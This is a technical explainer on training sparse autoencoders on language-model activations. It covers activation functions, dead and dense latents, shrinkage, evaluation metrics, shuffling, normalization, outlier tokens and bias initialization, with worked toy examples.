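# Training sparse autoencoders: initialization, normalization, penalties, dead latents and optimizer settings

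## What is trained and how training can fail

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that approximates the internal activations of a larger network as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers who study what neural networks compute internally use SAEs mostly on language models. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector of d numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. Single coordinates of this vector seldom have a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap. An SAE is meant to separate these concepts. It has m hidden units, called latents, where m is usually much larger than d, and it is trained to reconstruct each activation using only a few of them. When this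 works, a latent often corresponds to something a person can recognise. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and found latents that respond to text inside quotation marks.

Training optimises two quantities that are easy to compute, how closely the SAE rebuilds the activation and how few latents it uses, because nobody has a list of the correct latents to train against. The hope is that this produces useful latents, but it doesn't always, and a run can finish with most of its latents inactive.

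### The network and its loss

Each latent has two vectors of its own. The SAE multiplies the activation by the latent's encoder row to find how strongly the latent responds, and it adds the latent's decoder column, scaled by that response, to the reconstruction. Most later work starts from a design that researchers at Anthropic published in 2023:

```
z = W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc      pre-activations, one per latent
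f = σ(z)                           latent values, mostly zero
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec                reconstruction
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁               loss for one token
```

Here x is the activation, W_enc holds the m encoder rows, and W_dec holds the m decoder columns. The decoder bias b_dec is a learned vector that the SAE subtracts from the input and adds back at the end (some papers leave out the subtraction). The encoder bias b_enc shifts each latent's pre-activation. σ sets most pre-activations to zero, and a latent fires on a token when its value after σ is above zero. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which is the sparsity coefficient λ times the sum of the latent values.

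A toy version has d = 2 and m = 3. Let the decoder columns be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and let each encoder row equal its decoder column. Let the decoder bias be (1, 1), every encoder bias be −0.2, and λ be 0.4. Let σ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a token has activation (4, 3). Subtracting the decoder bias leaves (3, 2). The pre-activations are 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 for the first latent, 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for the second and −1.8 − 1.6 − 0.2 = −3.6 for the third. ReLU keeps the first two and sets the third to zero, so the reconstruction is 2.8 × (1, 0) + 1.8 × (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (3.8, 2.8). Each coordinate is 0.2 too low, so the squared error is 0.08. The penalty is 0.4 × (2.8 + 1.8) = 1.84, and the loss is 0.08 + 1.84 = 1.92.

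Each training step computes the gradient of this loss, averaged over a batch of thousands of tokens, and adjusts every weight and bias to lower it. A full run typically uses a billion tokens or more. The decoder columns in the toy example all have length one because, without some such constraint, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the columns to match.

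### Four ways of making latents sparse

The choice of σ settles which knobs a run has, and so which settings can go wrong.

**ReLU** is the original activation function. Sparsity comes only from the L1 penalty, so λ has to be tuned, and the number of latents that fire is known only after training.

**TopK** keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest. This sets the number of active latents in advance, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty, though Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary term to keep latents from dying.

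*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces **BatchTopK**, which keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so each token has k active latents on average. After training, a token's result should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so the SAE uses a fixed threshold instead. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest kept activation in each batch over many batches.

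**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Pre-activations above θ pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on the number of active latents rather than on their sizes. This number changes in steps as θ varies, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to train θ. They replace it with a straight-through estimator, an artificial derivative that is nonzero only when a pre-activation falls in a narrow window around θ. Training therefore requires choosing a penalty coefficient λ, an initial θ and a window width.

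A second toy token separates the four. Its activation, (1.4, 1.1), is close to the decoder bias, and its pre-activations are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.52.

| Activation function | Values kept on (4, 3) | Values kept on (1.4, 1.1) | Average latents active | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.8, 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.065 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.045 |
| BatchTopK, k = 1, both tokens in one batch | 2.8, 1.8 | none | 1 | 0.125 |
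| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 2.8, 1.8 | none | 1 | 0.125 |

TopK uses a latent on the token that hardly needs one and cannot give an extra latent to the token that needs two. The toy example exaggerates the damage, because a real TopK run would have learned different weights, but the effect also occurs at full scale. On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Bussmann and colleagues measured lower reconstruction error for BatchTopK than for TopK at the same average k. Their BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The difference between JumpReLU and BatchTopK is less clear. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on synthetic data, finds them roughly similar in quality. BatchTopK with a fixed threshold after training is still used, for instance for every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

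### The ways a run fails

**Dead latents.** A latent is dead if it has not fired over some stated number of tokens, often 10 million. Without remedies, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. Dead latents waste computation, and reconstruction got substantially worse. With two remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. The death rate also depends on the network being studied. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical configurations on different networks and got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

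What makes death so persistent is that a silent latent gets no gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for latent i's encoder row on one token is the product

```
(∂L/∂f_i) × σ′(z_i) × (x − b_dec)
```

and the gradient for its decoder column is −2 f_i (x − x̂). When z_i is negative, ReLU is flat there, so σ′(z_i) = 0 and the first expression vanishes. The latent's value f_i is also zero, so the second vanishes too. The L1 penalty adds nothing, since it reaches the weights only through f_i. In the toy, the third latent fires only on activations that lie down and to the left of (1, 1). If no token in the data lies there, its gradient is zero on every token, and averaging over a batch of zeros gives zero. The other two latents may be reconstructing badly, and a small rotation of the third might fix it, but nothing in the gradient carries that information to its weights.

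Latents can also die in a TopK SAE. A latent can have a positive pre-activation on every token and still never rank among the top k, so its output and gradient are always zero. Simon and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a large constant offset in the activations makes the same k latents rank highest on every input. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, 99.2% are then dead before training begins. In a JumpReLU SAE, the threshold can still learn from pre-activations that fall just short of it, but the window in *Jumping Ahead* is only 0.001 wide, on activations scaled to a mean square of one.

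A dead latent's own weights don't change. It can become active again only if something else changes, such as the decoder bias shifting its pre-activations or the pre-activations of stronger latents falling below its own. This is why most training recipes include a method for reviving dead latents.

**Latents that fire too often.** Some latents fire on a large share of tokens, though this is rarer than never firing. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted latents active on more than 10% of tokens in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more of them than Gated SAEs, which separate the decision to fire from the estimate of size, but they were never more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret. The problem grows when a run allows too many active latents. On GPT-2 small, where d = 768, Gao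 and colleagues found many dense latents at k = 512. With k that close to d, an SAE can do well without being very sparse, by learning the k directions that explain the most variance and using them all the time.

**Shrinkage** is the systematic underestimation of activation sizes that an L1 penalty causes. In the toy example, latent values of 3 and 2 would reconstruct (4, 3) perfectly, with a penalty of 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. Values of 2.8 and 1.8 reconstruct it less accurately but give a lower total loss of 1.92. For a latent orthogonal to the other active latents, with true size a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2. At λ = 0.4, each active latent is therefore 0.2 too small, whatever its true size.

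In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measure this in real SAEs by dividing the average squared length of the reconstructions by the average dot product of reconstruction and input. An unbiased SAE scores 1; the toy's two tokens give 0.94 under ReLU. Their ReLU SAEs scored below 1, and their scores fell as λ rose. When they froze the directions of finished ReLU SAEs and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent, the bias went away, but most of the fidelity gap between ReLU and Gated SAEs remained. This suggests that the L1 penalty also leaves the SAE with worse directions. Gao and colleagues found something similar when they kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and solved for the best latent values. On average the values went up in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, and the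 correction closed only part of the gap between the two.

**Divergence**, in which the loss grows instead of falling, is the easiest failure to notice. Gao and colleagues had to clip gradients (cap their size) to keep their GPT-4 SAEs stable at higher learning rates. Their auxiliary loss also very occasionally produced invalid numbers at large scale, and they set it to zero whenever that happened so the run could continue. A run that finishes with no visible fault can still yield a different dictionary from a run that differs only in its random seed.

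### Comparing two runs

Three numbers describe most finished SAEs. **L0** is the average number of latents active per token. **Normalized MSE** is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a constant. **Loss recovered** asks how well the language model still works with the SAE's output in place of its own activations. If H_orig is the model's normal next-token prediction loss, H* its loss with the reconstructions substituted, and H_0 its loss with zeros substituted, then

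```
loss recovered = (H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)
```

The percentage of loss recovered tends to make SAEs look good because it compares them with zeroing the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to), which severely damages a language model's predictions. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss, yet with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The percentages also can't be compared between different parts of a model. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, according to Rajamanoharan and colleagues in the Gated SAE paper, the normal loss is 2.54. Zeroing the residual stream raises it to 19.59, while zeroing the output of the MLP (the layer's feed-forward block) raises it only to 2.69. An SAE that adds 0.1 to the loss would thus recover 99.4% at the residual stream but only about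 a third at the MLP output. Their later work reports the raw increase in loss instead. Within a single site, the two measures rank SAEs identically.

Fidelity numbers are hard to interpret without L0. In the toy table, ReLU has half the error of BatchTopK, but it also uses 1.5 latents per token against 1. The standard way to compare methods is to train several SAEs of each kind at different values of λ or k and plot error against L0. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) plots this curve for ReLU SAEs by varying λ, and error rises steadily as L0 falls. One method beats another if its curve is lower over the relevant range of L0.

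Comparing SAEs at a single L0 is harder when the training method doesn't directly control L0. Bussmann and colleagues object that *Jumping Ahead* picked the SAEs nearest to a target L0, and so sometimes compared SAEs with clearly different sparsity. Gao and colleagues interpolate between their SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* uses a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches the target.

When comparing SAEs, the range of L0 values tested matters as much as matching L0 between methods. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs and recommends training at several sparsities between L0 20 and 200. Below an L0 of 100, the methods differed clearly in loss recovered, with BatchTopK best and ReLU worst. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences faded, though ReLU still lagged. The paper calls the error-against-L0 curve "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of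 quality.

Comparisons between SAEs should also match dictionary size. An SAE with more latents can reach a low error more easily, and an infinitely wide one could reconstruct any activation with a single latent and reveal nothing. A comparison at equal size can still be unfair if one method needs more compute to train, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU SAEs in their Gated SAE comparison 50% more latents to match the extra compute that gating needs.

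The percentage of latents counted as dead depends on how many tokens they are observed over. A latent that fires with probability p on each token stays silent through N independent tokens with probability of about e^(−pN). A latent that fires on average once in a million tokens therefore has a 37% chance of looking dead over 1 million tokens, but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance over 10 million. If an SAE has many rare latents, its measured death rate can vary widely with the number of tokens, even when its weights are the same. Simon and colleagues' formula for death at initialization also depends on sample size. For activations whose mean is five times as large as their variation, it predicts that 20% of latents have no positive pre-activation in a sample of 100,000 tokens, and 15% in a sample of 10 million.

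Published definitions of a dead latent differ enough to matter. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. *Jumping Ahead* uses a threshold of firing on fewer than one token in 10 million, measured over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a latent that fired once can still count as dead. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which applies a BatchTopK SAE to a molecule-generating network, treats a latent as dead if it did not fire during the preceding epoch (one full pass through the training data), so the length of the window depends on the size of the dataset.

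## Collecting, shuffling and scaling the activations

An SAE trains on activations collected by running the language model on text. The order in which they reach the SAE affects how noisy its gradients are, and their scale affects how strongly the sparsity penalty acts.

### From text to training batches

In most recipes, the training code runs the language model on several passages of text, called contexts, and records the activation of every token at the chosen layer. It stores activations from many contexts in a block of memory called a buffer and shuffles them. Each training step takes a batch from the buffer. When the buffer runs low, the code adds activations from new text and shuffles again.

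Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide to the open-source library SAELens, gives a small example with d = 1,024. The language model processes 16 contexts of 256 tokens at a time, which yields 4,096 activations. The buffer holds 64 such batches, or 262,144 activations from 1,024 contexts. At 32-bit precision, one activation takes 1,024 × 4 bytes = 4 KiB, so the buffer takes 1 GiB. Memory grows in proportion to d. Meta's Llama-3.1 8B has d = 4,096, so an activation takes 8 KiB even at 16-bit precision, and a buffer of 500,000 takes about 3.8 GiB.

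Recipes differ in when they refill the buffer. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a buffer of roughly 500,000 tokens and refills it once training has used half, so activations from older text mix with the new ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains transcoders (relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input), tops up a buffer of 163,840 entries before every draw of 8,192. It keeps only 512 random tokens from each sequence, which wastes some of the language model's computation but fits more texts into the same memory.

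Context length also matters because it determines which activations the SAE is trained on. Gao and colleagues found that tokens at later positions are harder to reconstruct, and suggest that the activations there carry more features. They used contexts of 64 tokens, so their SAEs were not trained on activations past position 64. Decode Research says that longer contexts produce better SAEs but slow down training.

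### Why neighbouring tokens make a poor batch

Tokens from the same context have related activations because the model computes them from much of the same text. Suppose that one context in a hundred is French and that some latent should learn to detect French. A shuffled batch of 4,096 tokens contains about 41 French tokens. An unshuffled batch of 16 whole contexts, each 256 tokens long, contains no French 85% of the time and otherwise contains at least 256 French tokens. The average gradient over many batches is the same either way, but without shuffling, the latent learns nothing about French on most steps and gets a very large gradient on the rest.

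A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much noise this adds. If a batch of n tokens comes in groups of c, and any two tokens in a group have correlation ρ, then averaging over the batch removes only as much noise as this many independent tokens would:

```
n_eff = n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)
```

For the unshuffled batch, n = 4,096 and c = 256. With an illustrative ρ of 0.05, n_eff is about 300. At the same ρ, a random batch from the 1 GiB buffer is equivalent to about 3,400 independent tokens, since only about one pair of tokens in a thousand shares a context. Correlation is less of a problem for very large batches of short contexts. Gao and colleagues trained with batches of 131,072 tokens. Without shuffling, such a batch would contain 2,048 different contexts and be equivalent to about 31,600 independent tokens, though the SAE would still have to process all 131,072.

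### Evidence on shuffling

Practitioners have disagreed about how much shuffling matters. In some early, informal experiments on a one-layer transformer, the runs without shuffling did at least as well as the shuffled ones. This is weak evidence, since there were only a few such runs and a one-layer model probably carries less shared context from token to token than a large one does. Others think unshuffled training reaches the same result with a suitable learning rate and batch size, but probably needs substantially more compute. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that with well-chosen optimizer settings, the loss their SAEs converged to did not depend strongly on batch size. If a correlated batch behaves like a smaller independent one, it should make training less efficient but leave the final loss about the same.

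The closest measurement from 2025 is in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), which fine-tunes finished SAEs on how much they change the language model's predictions. This requires whole sequences in their original order, so the activations cannot be shuffled. Fine-tuning for 25 million tokens gave nearly the same SAEBench scores with batches of 2 sequences as with batches of 32, where each sequence was 1,024 tokens long. Drawing a batch from only two documents therefore did no visible harm. But these SAEs already had good dictionaries when fine-tuning began, and neither batch size was tested with shuffled data, so the result is weak evidence about training from scratch.

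Recent recipes still shuffle the activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes tokens across documents to avoid unstable training, and reports that a buffer of a million tokens gives a "reasonably uniform shuffle". Since a buffer takes up a few gigabytes, shuffling seems worthwhile even if the benefit turns out to be small.

### Fresh activations or stored ones

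A rolling buffer discards each activation after one training step. Storing activations on disk instead lets several SAEs share one pass of the language model and allows shuffling across the whole collection, but it takes a lot of space. At 8 KiB each, 1.28 billion activations from Llama-3.1 8B take up 9.54 TiB.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, asked how many distinct activations a run needs if it goes over them repeatedly. They trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs with k = 32 on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, keeping the total number of training tokens fixed within each comparison. With 16,000 latents and 128 million training tokens, an SAE explained 58% of the variance after 128 passes over 1 million activations, and 64% after a single pass over 128 million. An SAE can't learn a feature that is absent from the stored activations, however many times it goes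 over them. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has a 90% chance of being absent from 1 million activations, and a 14% chance of being absent from 20 million.

Beyond a certain size, though, more variety barely improved explained variance. The table gives the smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best value in runs of 1.28 billion tokens.

| Latents | Distinct activations | Storage | Passes |
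|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 153 GiB | 64 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 305 GiB | 32 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 610 GiB | 16 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 8 |

Doubling the dictionary doubles the activations needed. Koriagin and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula borrowed from work on repeating text in language model training. U distinct activations, each repeated R extra times, are worth

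```
N_eff = U × [1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))]
```

fresh ones. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. In their fit it is about 24 for 16,000 latents and about 8 for 128,000, so larger dictionaries wear out a stored set sooner.

In runs of 640 million tokens, reconstruction for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 32,000 latents levelled off at 40 million distinct activations, the same number as for BatchTopK. SAEs trained on mathematical text needed 80 million. The exact sizes are less certain than the pattern, since each comes from a single run and depends on the tolerance. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 in the 640-million-token runs doubled the required set at three of the four dictionary sizes. Reconstruction is also not the only relevant measure, since feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over part of its role, got worse at two dictionary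 sizes as the number of distinct activations grew.

### One constant for the whole dataset

Activation norms differ between models and between layers of the same model, as plots in *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* show for GPT-2 small, LLaMA-2 and Gemma. In the same post's small experiments on GPT-2, SAEs trained with the same L1 coefficient λ at every layer had very different L0 at different layers.

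Part of the reason is that the two terms of the loss grow at different rates. Multiply every activation by c, and let the latent values and the decoder bias grow by c too. The squared error grows by c² but the L1 penalty only by c:

```
L = c²‖x − x̂‖² + λc‖f‖₁ = c² (‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/c)‖f‖₁)
```

A coefficient of λ on the larger activations therefore acts like λ/c on the original ones. At λ = 0.4 the penalty reduces every active latent by 0.2, as in the earlier toy example, so a latent whose true value is 3 loses 7%. If the activations were a tenth as large and λ stayed the same, the true value would be 0.3 and the latent would lose two thirds.

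Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) multiplies the whole dataset by one constant, s = √d / (mean norm), which makes the mean norm √d. The aim is for a given λ to have the same effect on models of different sizes. A vector of norm √d has an average squared coordinate of 1, and its dot product with a random unit vector has a typical size of 1 whatever d is. So the amount that λ subtracts from each latent has the same size relative to the background response in narrow and wide models.

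In practice, λ carries over only roughly from one site to another. Anthropic trained SAEs with 131,072 latents at three sites in small transformers. At λ = 5, L0 was 39 at the MLP of a one-layer model, 70 at an MLP of a four-layer model and 33 at the four-layer model's residual stream. At λ = 2, L0 was 100, 264 and 82 respectively. A λ that works at one site is therefore a good first guess at another, but reaching a particular L0 still requires tuning.

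TopK SAEs have no λ, and Gao and colleagues found that theirs worked across a very wide range of input scales. JumpReLU SAEs are more sensitive to input scale, because a threshold or window width that suits activations of one size does not suit another. Decode Research recommends the √d scaling for its version of Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe, whose default settings assume it.

This scaling discards no information and is easy to undo after training. Multiplying both biases and any JumpReLU thresholds by 1/s gives an SAE that works directly on the original activations, with the same encoder and decoder directions and latent values 1/s times as large. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) similarly folds the mean and standard deviation of its first buffer into the finished weights.

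### Rescaling every token separately

Per-token normalization gives each activation its own scaling constant. One version rescales every activation to norm √d. Another, usually called per-token LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the activation's d coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. This average is a single number for each token, and subtracting the dataset's mean activation is a separate step. The table applies all three methods to two activations with d = 4, the second ten times the first.

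| Method | (4, 3, 1, 0) becomes | (40, 30, 10, 0) becomes | Needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant | (0.29, 0.21, 0.07, 0) | (2.85, 2.14, 0.71, 0) | One number for the dataset |
| Each token to norm √d | (1.57, 1.18, 0.39, 0) | (1.57, 1.18, 0.39, 0) | One number per token |
| Per-token LayerNorm | (1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26) | (1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26) | Two numbers per token |

After per-token normalization, the SAE cannot distinguish activations that differ only in length. Its latents describe only direction, so the original length has to come from somewhere else. *ScopeSAE* (2026) normalizes per token because it trains one SAE on activations from many layers, whose scales vary. It stores each token's mean and standard deviation to restore them at inference. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rescales each token's activation to length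 √d to keep the scale consistent across models.

A transformer layer normalizes the residual stream before using it, so losing an activation's length does not change the layer's output. Gao and colleagues give this normalization as their reason for training on normalized activations. But the layer adds its output to the unnormalized stream, and the same output changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's. An SAE's reconstruction therefore needs its original length back before it replaces the activation in the language model.

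Training can also fail if nothing restores the activation's norm. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) studies SAEs whose latents respond to the angle between the activation and the encoder row, not to the activation's length. In short test runs, every variant that restored each token's norm after decoding had no dead latents and explained about 55% of the variance. Without this step, about 89% of latents died and the SAEs explained only 8–14%, because the decoder had to produce vectors of the right length from latent values that carried no information about length. One variant that could learn how strongly latent values should depend on the norm worked without the restoring step, with no dead latents and 77% of the variance explained.

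For an ordinary TopK SAE, per-token rescaling does little about dead latents by itself. It multiplies all of a token's pre-activations by the same factor (apart from any bias terms), so the same k latents are selected, as Simon and colleagues point out. In BatchTopK, tokens in a batch share the same slots. A token with ten times the usual norm has pre-activations about ten times as large, so it should take slots that ordinary tokens could have used.

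### First tokens and other outliers

Such tokens are common. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the norm of the residual stream at the first position of a context is more than ten times that at other positions, except in the earliest layers and the last layer. Research on these massive activations links them to attention, since later tokens attend to the first one when no other token is useful.

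High-norm tokens have a disproportionate effect on a squared-error loss. In a context of 64 tokens where the first has ten times the norm of the rest, the first contributes 100 of 163 units of squared norm, or 61%. In a context of 1,024 tokens it still contributes 9%. The outlier also changes the single scaling constant. It raises the mean norm of the 64-token context by 14%, so ordinary tokens end up with a norm of 0.88√d after scaling, and the sparsity penalty λ is effectively 14% stronger for them than intended.

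Per-token normalization reduces the first token's weight to that of any other, and Gao and colleagues believe this is one of its main effects. Even with this normalization, the first position causes problems in GPT-2 small. The SAE's normalized error is unusually low there, but replacing the activation with its reconstruction hurts the language model's predictions more than at other positions. Their SAEs at layer 8 always contained a latent for the first position, which was active on about 30% of tokens. Its smaller activations at other positions had no clear meaning.

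Another option is to leave these tokens out of training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this works on some models and fails on others. In Llama-3.1 8B, the first principal component accounted for 97% of the activations' variance, but only 3% without the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% because massive activations also occur at other positions. Filtering activations by norm removes them at any position. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm each removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers tested, so the exact cutoff hardly matters.

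The outliers can also make a poor SAE look good. Delisle and Tan's SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Qwen Scope, a set of published SAEs for Qwen models, the error outside that direction was 92 to 220 times the reported error. When extreme-norm activations were excluded from the evaluation, the two errors were nearly equal.

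Delisle and Tan propose keeping every token and removing the dominant direction from the SAE's input, then adding it back to the output. On tokens with massive activations, a standard TopK SAE with k = 64 used about 63 of its active latents on this direction in three of their models. Removing it lowered the error on everything else by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% on the other models. Their dictionaries had only 4d latents and were trained on only 5 million distinct activations, so the gain at larger sizes is uncertain.

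An SAE trained without first tokens can't be expected to reconstruct them well. When the SAE is inserted into the language model, the model should therefore keep its original activations at those positions. This is also necessary for a fair measurement of loss recovered.

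## The bias terms and the mean of the activations

Scaling changes the length of the activations but does not centre them. The average activation at a layer, μ, is usually some distance from zero, so every token's activation includes the same offset. The decoder bias and the encoder bias can both compensate for it. On some models, the initial values of these biases determine which latents can fire at the start of training.

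### What the decoder bias does

Adding the decoder bias to every reconstruction supplies the constant part of the activation without any latent firing, so that part takes none of a TopK SAE's k slots and adds nothing to an L1 penalty. Subtracting the same bias from every input, where it is called the pre-encoder bias, makes the latents respond to how a token's activation differs from a typical one.

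The toy SAE from the first section shows why subtracting the decoder bias matters. Its decoder bias is (1, 1), and its third latent has encoder row (−0.6, −0.8) and encoder bias −0.2. For the activation (0, 0.5), subtracting the decoder bias leaves (−1, −0.5). The third latent's pre-activation is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it fires. Without the subtraction, the pre-activation is −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, so the latent does not fire. If the activations cluster around (1, 1), the latent would fire on almost none of them without the subtraction.

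An SAE that doesn't subtract the decoder bias from its input can express the same functions as one that does, because W_enc(x − b_dec) is W_enc x minus a constant for each latent, and the encoder bias can supply that constant. For the same reason, the subtraction in a trained SAE can be folded into its encoder bias. The two biases behave differently during training, though. A silent latent gets no gradient, so training can't raise its encoder bias. The decoder bias still gets a gradient from the reconstruction error and the live latents, and if the encoder subtracts it, changing it shifts every pre-activation, including those of silent latents.

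Recipes differ in the starting value of the decoder bias, and at least two start it at zero. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe does this and does not subtract the bias from the input. Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, a set of practical notes last updated in November 2025, does subtract it, but still starts it at zero because, in Stevens's view, the SAE will learn the mean by itself.

The alternative is to estimate the centre of the activations from a sample before training. The estimate can be the mean or the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations (the mean has the smallest total squared distance). If 99 activations sit at (1, 1) and one sits at (1001, 1), the mean is (11, 1) but the geometric median is still (1, 1). Gao and colleagues start from the geometric median. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, a documentation page for an open-source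 training library, also recommends the geometric median over zeros because it is more robust to skewed activations.

### A constant shift and a varying signal

How much the starting point matters depends on the size of the offset, and Simon and colleagues work out how. They consider an SAE at initialization, with both biases at zero and each encoder row w_i a random vector of length one. Writing the activation as its mean plus a remainder splits the pre-activation in two:

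```
z_i  =  w_i · μ   +   w_i · (x − μ)
        shift         signal
```

The shift is the same for every token, and only the signal depends on what the token contains.

Suppose d = 1,000, one coordinate is always close to 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A random row of length one typically has a weight of about ±0.03 on any given coordinate. The large coordinate therefore contributes roughly +30 or −30 to the pre-activation on every token, while the other 999 together contribute only about ±1. A latent shifted by −30 never fires, and one shifted by +30 has a positive pre-activation on every token. Only the few latents with a weight close to zero on the large coordinate respond to content.

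Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by the outlier severity

```
γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖
```

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. In the example γ is about 32. Only the lengths of the two vectors count, so ten coordinates with a mean of 316 each would give the same γ as one coordinate with a mean of 1,000.

### How many latents start out dead

For a random row, the signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d, and the shifts of different latents have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. Dividing the shifts by the signal's standard deviation cancels d, so the scaled shifts are spread around zero with a standard deviation of γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖.

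A latent with a negative shift fires only if the signal overcomes the shift on at least one token. In a sample of N tokens, the largest signal is about C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) standard deviations, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. A latent whose shift is below −C is dead by ReLU, meaning that its pre-activation never rises above zero. The expected share of such latents is

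```
P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)
```

A TopK SAE sets a higher bar, since a latent must also rank among the k largest on some token. When γ is large, the signal cannot reorder latents whose shifts lie far apart, so nearly the same k latents win on every token. The bar is then the shift that only a fraction k/m of latents exceed, which is t_k × γ in units of the signal, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m). The signal can lift a latent by about C at most, so

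```
P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)
```

If k = 64, m = 8,192 and γ = 5, then t_k = 2.42 and the shifts have a standard deviation of 5. Twenty percent of latents have a shift below −4.26, which is 0.85 standard deviations below zero. The top-k threshold is 2.42 × 5 = 12.1, so a latent needs a shift of at least 12.1 − 4.26 = 7.8, or 1.57 standard deviations above zero, to clear it even once. For 94% of latents, the shift is smaller than this.

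| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top k | Latents that can fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 10 | 34% | 98% | about 190 |
| 20 | 42% | 99% | about 110 |
| 50 | 47% | 99% | about 80 |

The top-k column includes the latents that never rise above zero. As γ grows, the ReLU share approaches one half, because a random row is equally likely to point towards the mean or away from it.

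### Tests on synthetic and real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic data in which they set γ directly. The share of latents that died rose steadily with γ, and the ReLU formula predicted it closely. The TopK formula was accurate only above γ = 3, because at smaller values the signal can still reorder the latents, which breaks the assumption of a fixed threshold. Death rates were the same whether γ was raised by enlarging the mean or by shrinking the variation, which supports the view that they depend on the ratio of the two.

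They then measured death at initialization for 454 model-layer pairs from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. Ranking the pairs by γ agreed well with ranking them by death, with a Spearman correlation (1 is perfect agreement) of 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Neither formula has a parameter fitted to these data.

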